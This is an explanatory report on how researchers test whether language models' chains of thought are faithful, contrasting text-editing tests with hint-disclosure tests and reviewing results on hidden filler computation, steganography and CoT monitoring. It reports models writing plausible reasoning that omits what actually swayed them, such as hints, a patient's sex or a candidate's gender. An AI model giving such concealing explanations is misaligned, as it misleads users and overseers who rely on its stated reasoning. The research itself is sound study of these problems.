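# Token-level and content-level causal claims in tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

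## Two questions about a model's written reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. The user's question and whatever the model has written so far make up its context window, the text it works from. Many models write out some working before they answer, and researchers call this working the chain of thought (below also "the reasoning" or "the text"). It is written in ordinary language, so it looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether it really is such an account in two main ways. Some edit the written text and see whether the answer changes. Others plant an influence in the question and see whether the text mentions it. These tests answer different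 questions, but their results are easy to confuse.

### Left-to-right generation and the chain of thought

For a prompt $x$ and an output $z$, *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal judgment, gives the standard formula:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written, not on later tokens. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is built to ensure this. In a transformer, the computation at one position draws on other positions through attention, which gives each position a weight. The causal mask, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the scores are turned into weights, so every later position gets a weight of zero. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, explains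 that the mask is needed because the whole passage is available during training, but later tokens do not yet exist when the model is in use.

The output then splits into reasoning tokens followed by answer tokens. The order matters because an answer cannot draw on reasoning that comes after it. When Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked a Qwen model to state its answer before its reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 67 percent relative to the usual order.

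Writing helps a model reason because, within one step, information moves only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. A written token is the only way to get a late layer's result back to the early layers for further work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory, which a transformer must use for any task with enough sequential steps. They add that this guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the text, so other reasoning that mattered may be missing.

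### What "faithful" means

The usual definition of faithfulness predates the interest in chains of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model decided. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case there. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test whether it is faithful, since people who could judge that would not need the explanation.

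The definition is hard to apply because nobody can yet compare a model's "reasoning process" directly with its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature. Each group of researchers had picked a property that a faithful explanation should have and tested for it. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought strict faithfulness was probably unattainable, since an explanation is an approximation and loses something, and they called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

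In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this definition to text that a model writes before answering. Many of the explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, such as heat maps over the input, are separate from the computation they describe. A chain of thought is part of that computation, because the model conditions on the text when it produces the answer. This raises two questions about the text. The first is whether writing it affected the answer, and the second is whether it describes what affected the answer.

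### One diagram, two readings

Researchers often start from a simple picture:

**question → reasoning → answer**

The question causes the reasoning, and the reasoning causes the answer. The meaning of this claim depends on what "question," "reasoning" and "answer" refer to.

Suppose first that they stand for literal strings, three stretches of text in the context window. The causal mask then rules out every arrow that points backwards, from answer to reasoning or from reasoning to question. With $q$, $r$ and $a$ for the three strings, any left-to-right model satisfies

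$$p(r, a \mid q) = p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, r).$$

The simple picture adds the claim that the last factor does not depend on $q$, so $p(a \mid q, r) = p(a \mid r)$. The question clearly affects the reasoning, and it clearly affects the answer by some route. It is still unclear whether the question also affects the answer directly, without going through the written reasoning, and how strongly. In the extreme case, the reasoning has no effect on the answer and all of the question's influence is direct.

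To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers can keep the question and alter the reasoning, which is a text intervention. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, it must have come from the question. If the answer changes, the text matters, though the question may also affect the answer directly. To test for that direct effect, researchers have to keep the reasoning word for word and alter the question.

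Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, did both. For one they corrupted the numbers or assertions in the model's reasoning. For the other they left the reasoning alone and inserted a sentence such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer, into the instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave opposite results on two kinds of arithmetic:

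| Accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo | Long addition | School word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Original question and reasoning | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Same question, corrupted reasoning | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Biased question, same reasoning | 22.8% | 74.6% |

On addition the model followed the question and all but ignored its written reasoning, while on the word problems it did the reverse. Bao and colleagues sort such results into four structures: a chain, where the question affects the answer only through the reasoning; a "common cause", where the question drives both reasoning and answer; full connection, where question and reasoning both affect the answer; and isolation, where neither intervention has an effect. A follow-up with newer models, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), found the chain on five of six tasks for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning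 to reason at length. These labels depend on whether an effect reached statistical significance, so a missing link means only that the test detected no effect. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that every language model is fully connected to some extent.

Some researchers define faithfulness as the absence of a direct arrow from prompt to answer. In *CASE* (2026), a chain of thought is faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats any direct route as a shortcut that makes the reasoning unfaithful. While the model writes the reasoning, it also computes internal states that hold information about the instruction, and the answer can draw on those states. *CASE* counts this as influence through the reasoning, though anyone who takes the diagram to refer only to strings of text would count it as bypassing the reasoning.

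The argument from the causal mask applies only to models that generate text left to right. Masked diffusion language models refine all positions in parallel, so the answer can settle after the reasoning even when it appears earlier in the text. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the diffusion model LLaDA lost at most about 14 percent of its accuracy when the answer had to come first. In such a model, the order of the reasoning and the answer in the text does not determine the direction of causation between them.

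Now suppose the words in the diagram stand for pieces of information. "Answer" means the choice the model ends up with, whenever it settles on it, and "reasoning" means the considerations the text presents and the work of going through them. We can't learn anything about this version from the mask. A model may settle on option B while it is still processing the question and then write a case for B. In that case the choice shaped the considerations, even though the string "B" comes last. The open question is then which pieces of information influenced the answer, and whether the ones in the text are among them.

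A *token-level* claim is about whether one stretch of text in the context window affects later text. A *content-level* claim is about whether the considerations stated in the reasoning are the ones that led the model to its answer.

### How the two readings came apart in 2024

The distinction comes from *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 essay in which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that researchers had become too dismissive of chains of thought. Finding out whether the reasoning reflects how a model reached its conclusion would require knowing how the model reached it, and no one does. In nostalgebraist's view, researchers had instead answered an easier question, whether the model uses any information besides what is in the text.

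The essay included the diagram and treated the two best-known papers of 2023 as tests of it. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), added biasing features to the questions. In nostalgebraist's summary, the reasoning stayed roughly constant while the answers changed. If so, the answer could not be a function of the written reasoning alone, and the results of both papers would have ruled out the diagram.

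A commenter, Reed, objected that the reasoning had changed to match the bias. When a user asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a sensible sentence, and suggested it was not, the model wrote that shooting from outside the eighteen is not a common phrase in soccer. The user's suggestion appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

Nostalgebraist agreed, adding that the text has to change if it is to justify a different answer. The same reply explained that if the nodes are literal strings, Lanham and colleagues had tested the diagram in a precise sense and found the additional arrow from question to answer. Turpin and colleagues had instead asked which pieces of information affect which others. Nostalgebraist considered a looser sense in which both papers might be testing the same picture, but thought that pursuing it would probably confuse more than clarify. The essay now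 has a note saying that its account of Turpin and colleagues was wrong, though not in a way that changes its overall conclusion.

Reed's comment also contains a slip. Reed reasoned that because the answer depended on information missing from the text, it was not a function of the text alone. This does not follow if the text is treated as a string. If the bias changes the text and the changed text then determines the answer, the answer is a function of the text alone, even though a reader of the text has no way of knowing about the bias.

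Recent papers tend to list the two lines of work separately. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) put studies that truncate, corrupt or paraphrase the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it in one group, and studies that use hints or altered inputs to see whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer in another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the same division and notes that most claims of unfaithfulness rest on the hint studies. Both lines of work are still described as research on faithfulness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the two methods differently but groups them as behavioural studies of faithfulness. According to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the word refers to a family of related constructs rather than a single quantity.

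### An invented example with both tests

In an invented example, a user asks a model, "A shop's sales fell by a tenth in March. What is the most likely cause? (A) Road works outside the shop. (B) A price rise in February. (C) Bad weather." The user adds the hint "A professor thinks the answer is B." The model writes that customers often take some weeks to react to higher prices and that road works rarely close a street completely. It then answers B without mentioning the professor.

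A researcher can now do two things. One is to delete the reasoning, leave the hint in place and make the model answer at once. The other is to remove the hint and let the model reason afresh. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so each test needs many runs. Write $p_{11}$ for the share of runs that end in B with both the hint and the reasoning present, $p_{10}$ for the share with the hint but no reasoning, and $p_{01}$ for the share with reasoning but no hint. Let $p_{11}$ be 90 percent, and suppose that the reasoning written under the hint never mentions the professor. Four patterns are possible:

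| Reasoning deleted, hint kept ($p_{10}$) | Hint removed, reasoning written afresh ($p_{01}$) | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| 10% answer B | 10% answer B | The model needed both the text and the hint to reach B. The text mattered, and it leaves out something that moved the answer. |
| 90% answer B | 10% answer B | The hint was enough without any text. The text made no difference, and it leaves out something that moved the answer. |
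| 10% answer B | 90% answer B | The model needed to write in order to reach B, and did not need the hint. There is no sign that the text leaves out an influence. |
| 90% answer B | 90% answer B | The model reaches B without the text and without the hint. Neither made a visible difference. |

The effect of the text is $p_{11} - p_{10}$ and the effect of the hint is $p_{11} - p_{01}$. The two differences share only the term $p_{11}$. A researcher who has measured $p_{11}$ and $p_{10}$ knows whether the text mattered, but $p_{01}$ could still be anything from zero to one. Likewise, measuring $p_{11}$ and $p_{01}$ does not determine $p_{10}$.

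Deleting the text leaves the professor's hint in the question, so the test cannot show what led the model to argue for B. If the hint is removed instead, the model can write a different text, and the test cannot show whether the text caused the change in the answer or only accompanied it. Testing the content-level claim also requires reading the reasoning to see whether it discloses the hint, meaning that it says the hint influenced the answer. Leaving the hint out counts as an omission only if the hint had an effect.

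In the last two rows, the model may have used the professor's opinion in runs where it would have reached B anyway, and removing the hint would not reveal that. The first row does not show that the argument about prices was false. That argument may well have tipped the model towards B after the hint led the model to write it. The results support the claim that the written reasoning was incomplete, because it left out a factor that mattered.

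The first row, where the answer needs the text but the text hides an influence on it, does occur, though people find it hard to imagine. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured these same probabilities on real tasks in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, Qwen3-8B sorted patients into ten thyroid conditions using 22 items of information, and the researchers removed single items from the record in place of hints. To ensure that the reasoning was needed, they looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent, but the written reasoning almost never used either.

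The patient's sex might still affect the answer through the reasoning, or it might enter separately when the model answers, with the reasoning doing another necessary part of the job. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the item, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the item into the prompt while holding the text and the internal states behind it fixed. The direct effect, which bypasses the written reasoning, was about 7 percent of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore ran through the reasoning, but left almost no trace in what the reasoning said. The models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and the figures describe large samples of answers, so they don't show which particular diagnosis the patient's sex had swayed.

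On ordinary multiple-choice questions with hints, the same researchers got a result closer to the second row. The model again often didn't mention the hint's influence, but it could pick the hinted option without writing any reasoning.

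## The view that the answer must depend on the written text

Many researchers who edit chains of thought hold that the written reasoning must affect the answer before it can count as faithful, or at least before a reader can rely on it. They worry that if a model can reach its answer without writing any reasoning, there is little reason to trust the reasoning it does write. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* applies this view to safety monitoring, arguing that reading the reasoning is informative only if the reasoning shapes the output. Lanham and colleagues made a more careful version of the argument in 2023, and most later tests of this kind derive from theirs.

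### Why dependence might matter

If a model settles on its answer before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning is post-hoc. The text may happen to be true, but the model would have given the same answer if it had written a different argument, or a bad one.

Suppose a weak model can't get the answer without writing. It is asked how much a farmer earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The model writes that nine eggs are left, then multiplies the written 9 by 2. The answer depends on the written number, so if the model had written 11, it would have answered $22. Because errors in the text lead to wrong answers, a model that does well on such problems must be writing down roughly the right calculation.

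Lanham and colleagues don't claim that this settles the matter. They accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful, but they claim that reasoning which is not post-hoc has fewer ways to be unfaithful. They name two remaining ways. The model might use the extra tokens for calculations that don't appear in the text, or the wording might carry information in a code that human readers can't see, which is a form of steganography. They also tested for these, intending each experiment to rule out one kind of failure.

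None of their experiments covers another kind of failure, in which something influences what the model writes without being mentioned in the text, as the patient's sex did in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases. So if the answer depends on the text, that removes one reason to distrust the text, but others remain.

### Four ways of editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues ran their main experiments on an assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks, including algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam (LogiQA), exam questions on 57 subjects (MMLU) and school science at two levels of difficulty (ARC). They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and treated each sentence as a step. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. After the reasoning,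 they used a fixed prompt to ask the model for the single most likely answer.

| Edit | What changes | What stays the same | What they measured | What a result can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The text stops after some sentence, and the model answers at once | The question and the sentences before the cut | How often the answer matches the one after the full text | If the answer changes: that it was already settled at the cut |
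| Planted mistake | One sentence gets an error, and the model writes the rest again | The question and the sentences before the error | How often the answer matches the original one | If the answer changes: that the model was ignoring the text |
| Filler | Dots replace the whole text | The question | Accuracy, for different numbers of dots | If accuracy does not rise: that extra tokens alone produce the benefit of reasoning |
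| Paraphrase | The wording of the opening sentences, after which the model writes the rest again | The question and the meaning of the opening | Accuracy | If accuracy holds up: that the benefit depends on the exact wording |

In tests that use truncation or planted mistakes, a change is the informative result because it shows that the answer was not yet settled, while tests that use filler or paraphrase rule something out when there is no change.

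In one AQuA question, 30 percent of an imaginary population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 percent. To plant a mistake, Lanham and colleagues had a separate model rewrite one sentence, changing the 24 percent to 20 percent. The original model continued from the altered text and got 6 percent, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. The written error had changed its answer. The researchers estimate that at least 80 percent of the planted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some answers may have stayed the same because the edit changed nothing important.

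### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues gave each task a single score. They plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the reasoning the model had been given. The curve is flat at 100 percent if the answer is settled from the start, but starts low and climbs if the answer depends on the text. The score, called the *area over the curve*, is the area between the curve and the 100 percent line. A higher score means less post-hoc reasoning.

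Take chains of $n$ sentences, and let $m_i$ be the share of samples in which the answer after $i$ sentences matches the answer after all $n$. The gap at that point is $g_i = 1 - m_i$. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used the same kind of score and approximated the area with trapezoids, which gives

$$\text{AOC} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{g_0 + g_n}{2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i\right).$$

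Here are two invented tasks with four-sentence chains:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: answers that match | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Task 2: answers that match | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

For task 1 the gaps are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.30. For task 2 it is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.525. The full text changes 60 percent of the answers in both tasks, but task 2 scores higher because the whole change occurs when the last sentence is added. When a task has chains of different lengths, Lanham and colleagues take a weighted average. If three quarters of the chains had four sentences and scored 0.30, and the rest had three sentences and scored 0.10, the task would score 0.25.

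A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. Scores do not reach 1 in practice, because even random guesses among five options match the original answer a fifth of the time.

### Results on the eight tasks

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points | AOC, truncation | AOC, planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
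| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The same model relied heavily on its text for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. The reasoning changed more than 60 percent of the answers on AQuA, but less than 10 percent on the two ARC tasks and OpenBookQA. Adding mistakes to the reasoning produced higher scores than truncating it on every task, probably because truncation only removes information, while a mistake points the model towards a different answer.

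Lanham and colleagues found little connection between how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning and how much that reasoning improves accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest scores for area over the curve, their measure of dependence, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by about one point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the scores are about the same as MMLU's. The measure counts every changed answer equally, whether it changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a model can depend on its text without benefiting from it.

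Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning. They had a model split each question into subquestions and answer each one in a separate context before combining the answers. Compared with ordinary chains of thought, sensitivity to truncation rose from 10.8 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale and sensitivity to planted mistakes rose from 9.6 to 33.6, while accuracy fell from 86.0 to 81.8 percent. A milder version, which kept all the subquestions in one context, raised sensitivity to mistakes to 28.7. But when the prompt contained a biasing feature, the model lost more accuracy with this version than with ordinary chains of thought (16.0 points against 11.3). At least in that comparison, making the answer depend more on the text did not protect the model from bias.

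### What happens after a planted mistake

When researchers plant a mistake in a model's reasoning and the answer doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model writes the rest of the reasoning itself. It may have continued as if the mistake weren't there, or it may have corrected the mistake in writing, which would clearly show that it used the earlier text.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* separates these cases. It takes chains that led to a correct answer, alters a single step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. A second model then sorts the continuations into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation, where the mistake leads to a wrong answer. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, errors propagated in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K (school word problems), 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent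 on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

A changed number in a GSM8K solution propagated 3.9 percent of the time, while the same kind of edit in the harder multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard propagated 64.5 percent of the time. Difficulty accounts for most of this difference, though the mistakes also differed between the benchmarks. This fits Lanham and colleagues' guess about AQuA and LogiQA that a model relies on its text when it can't do the task without it.

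The split between silent bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Rewording the instructions to the sorting model raised the share of recoveries it labelled as silent from 4 percent to 89 percent. The rate of error propagation doesn't depend on that wording, but on the hardest tasks the automatic labels differed from human ones. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators found propagation in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for the automatic labels, though the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

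The paper also states that it measured only the link from text to answer. A model that ignores a planted mistake may still have written an accurate account of its reasoning before the mistake was added. In this report's terms, the test supports a token-level claim.

### Filler

A chain of thought gives a model more positions at which to compute, whatever its words are. If that were the only benefit, the words might not matter. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with strings of dots, from none up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some, so extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit for the model they tested.

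The result applies to models of its time. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler either, but they warned against extrapolating to larger models, since nobody knew whether the failure was one of principle or of scale. Later evidence showed that it was mostly scale. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and made it answer immediately. It got 54 percent right without filler and about 72 percent with a hundred or more filler items. On small systems of equations, filler raised its accuracy from 31 to 61 percent.

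The model's internal states showed that it was using the dots to calculate. At the positions of the dots, these states held intermediate results, such as the two numbers the model had to add and later their sum. Copying the states at those positions from one question into another moved the first question's answer from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13 percent of cases the model gave that answer outright.

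This weakens one part of the 2023 argument. Lanham and colleagues could say that their model did no useful hidden work while producing uninformative text, but nobody can now assume this of a large model. This does not show that current models get most of their benefit from hidden work when they write real sentences. Brauer and colleagues compared written reasoning with dots on the equations. With written reasoning, each intermediate result appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it down, while with dots the states looked like the model's ordinary one-step calculation spread over more positions. But a model can write a calculation that it needs and do other work alongside it, and editing the text would reveal only the written part.

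### Paraphrase

Truncating a chain of thought, inserting mistakes into it, or replacing it with filler changes both its tokens and its meaning. If the answer then changes, the cause could be the change in meaning or some other property of the tokens. Paraphrasing changes the tokens but keeps the meaning, so it is the only one of the four edits that separates these two explanations.

Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the opening sentences of a chain without showing it the question, so that it could not add a better argument. The original model then continued from the reworded opening. They did not reword the end of the chain because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and a reworded "the correct answer is C" would trivially lead the model to answer C.

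Accuracy after paraphrasing was close to normal on almost all tasks. If the model had been hiding useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, rewording should have destroyed that information and lowered accuracy. A second measure was how often the answer stayed the same. If a code ran through the whole chain, rewording half of it should change the answer more often than rewording very little or nearly all of it, since the model would be left with half a message. In most cases this did not happen, though the results for the longest AQuA and LogiQA chains were slightly less clear.

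The accuracy figures are a limited test of the hypothesis that hidden information produces the gain from reasoning, because most of these tasks had hardly any gain to lose. The gain was under one point on ARC Easy, about one point on LogiQA and negative on HellaSwag. AQuA, with a gain of 15 points, is the only task where losing a code responsible for the gain could have lowered accuracy by much.

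The paraphrase and planted-mistake results together are still the paper's best evidence that the *meaning* of the text matters. On AQuA, changing a sentence's meaning often changed the answer, but changing only its wording mostly did not. This goes somewhat beyond a token-level claim, because it identifies which property of the tokens affects the answer.

Paraphrase does not fully establish the content-level claim. In the shop example, it would leave the professor's hint in place, as deletion does, so it couldn't show whether the hint also had an effect.

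### Model size and easier sums

Lanham and colleagues then asked whether other models would rely on the text more. They used a simpler measure, the share of answers that stay the same when the model writes no reasoning. This measure is the leftmost point of the truncation curve, so it would not distinguish the two invented tasks above.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six of them, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including smaller models, which got little or no benefit from reasoning.

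Lanham and colleagues repeated the experiment with addition problems, where they could set the difficulty, because the eight tasks differ in many ways. The model had to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Answers stayed the same more often as models got larger and, at a given model size, more often on easier sums. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, although a larger model may also keep its answer because it can already do the sum.

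### Scoring one step at a time: the True Thinking Score

Chains of thought have grown from four sentences to hundreds, with false starts, checks and second attempts. A single score for such a long text doesn't show how its steps differ, so newer measures score each step.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a flaw in the obvious method, which is to corrupt one step and see whether the answer changes. This method finds steps that the answer needs, but misses steps that would have been sufficient on their own. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with a formula and then checks the result with coordinates. Corrupting the check doesn't change the answer, because the formula already gives it. Yet the model may have used the check, and the check might have been enough without the formula.

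Their True Thinking Score covers both. Let $s$ be the step, $C$ the steps before it and $y^*$ the answer the model gives after its full chain, right or wrong. A prime marks a corrupted version. For numbers, corrupting means adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3. Steps without numbers are deleted instead. After the step, a short cue makes the model answer at once, and the researchers read off the probability of $y^*$:

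$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

The left-hand difference tests whether the model needs the step when everything before it is intact, and the right-hand difference tests whether the step can restore the answer when everything before it is corrupted. If the coordinate check moves the probability from 0.94 to 0.95 with intact context and from 0.10 to 0.60 with corrupted context, the score is (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255. The obvious method would have given 0.01.

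Zhao and colleagues scored the reasoning steps of three small reasoning models on mathematics competitions and, in a separate experiment, on common-sense questions. They found that most steps scored close to zero, and they call low-scoring steps "decorative". For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a difficult American school competition, the mean score was about 0.03. Only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent above 0.7. High and low scores alternated within a chain, though later steps scored higher on average. About 12 percent of the steps in which the model appeared to check its own work scored below 0.005.

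They have some evidence that the score reflects something real in the model. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states at high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, then added it to the states at corrupted steps that the model had been ignoring. At the best layer, this made 55.5 percent of the Qwen model's correct AIME answers wrong, as if the model were now using the corrupted step. A random change of the same size made 1.5 percent wrong.

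"Decorative" overstates what a low score means. The model has to answer immediately after the step. Early in a long solution it may be far from the answer, so the probability of $y^*$ will be close to zero whether or not the step is corrupted. An early step that defines the right variable would then score near zero even if the rest of the solution depends on it. The formula leaves out any effect a step has through later steps, and this alone would tend to give later steps higher scores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways. The 2.3 percent is best read as the share of steps that greatly change the model's immediate answer.

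### The "reasoning horizon"

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked where in a chain the influence is greatest. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The margin, $\text{LD}$, is the highest logit of a correct token minus the highest logit of any other, divided by the typical spread of that model's logits so that different models can be compared. The drop, which they call NLDD (normalized logit difference decay), is

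$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the value is 75. If it falls from 4 to −2, so that a wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one, the value is 150. If it rises from 4 to 6, the value is −50.

The reasoning horizon is the step, leaving aside the opening one, with the highest average value. Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples of each of three tasks, using only examples the model got right. They report a consistent horizon at 70 to 85 percent of the chain, after which further steps have little effect or a harmful one, and suggest that the last 15 to 30 percent could be cut. Their figures for the individual models are more scattered:

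| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets (Dyck-n) | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| Chains of simple logic (PrOntoQA) | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine fall between 70 and 85 percent. In two of the nine, the peak is the last step, so nothing follows the horizon. The finding has to be the drop after the horizon, because any set of values has a highest one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the drop. The model may be ignoring the later steps, or the earlier steps may already have been enough. A model that finishes its sum at step 6 and restates the result in steps 7 and 8 would show a horizon at step 6 even if nothing were wrong with its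 reasoning.

On the logic task, Gemma answered 99 percent of the questions correctly with an average NLDD of −52.5, which means that damaging the reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. This suggests that the text does affect the answer, since the NLDD would be near zero if the text had no effect, and editing it moved the margin by about half its size. Yet Ye and colleagues call the result "anti-faithful" and describe the text as causally disconnected from the answer. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by taking absolute values, so that a step counts as influential whether it helps or hurts.

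### Answer lines and the position of a step

Scores near the end of a chain are also harder to interpret because many solutions finish with a line such as "The answer is 24", which a model may simply copy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B ready-made solutions to school word problems and corrupted the final third. Accuracy fell by 76 points, but by only 4 when the answer line was removed first. The model got 95 percent correct when the working was wrong but the answer line was right, and 40 percent when the working was right but the answer line was wrong.

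The effect is smaller in larger models, and a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1 percent of the time. But most step-by-step work has used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In those models, a high score on a late step may show only that the answer was written there. The same caution applies to the end of Lanham and colleagues' truncation curves, since cutting the final sentence usually removes the stated answer too.

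The design also affects which steps look important. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the model kept writing after the edit, and early mistakes propagated most often. Mistakes a quarter of the way through propagated 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.5 percent for those at three quarters. Zhao and colleagues made the model answer immediately and found higher scores for later steps. These results need not conflict, because an early mistake has more text to spread through if the model keeps writing, but less immediate effect on the answer if the model has to stop.

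## The view that the text must disclose what moved the answer

Other researchers are more interested in whether the written reasoning mentions what affected the answer than in whether the reasoning itself affected it. On this view, if something in the question swayed the model, a reader should be able to learn that from the text.

### Why disclosure might matter

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Most of its explanations cited the candidates' skills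 and ages, and none cited gender.

The reasons changed along with the choice. In one explanation, the model preferred the younger woman because only her description mentioned problem-solving. After the swap, it wrote that the older woman's age probably gave her more experience of life and work. Either argument may have decided the answer, so deleting the explanation might well change it. But an employer who read the explanation would still not know that the model favoured women, and a man who lost the job would have no grounds for complaint.

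A reader who believed these explanations would predict that swapping the genders makes no difference, and would be wrong. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to other questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, count Turpin and colleagues' 2023 study as a test of it. This gives the disclosure view a practical standard: the text should let a reader work out what would have changed the answer.

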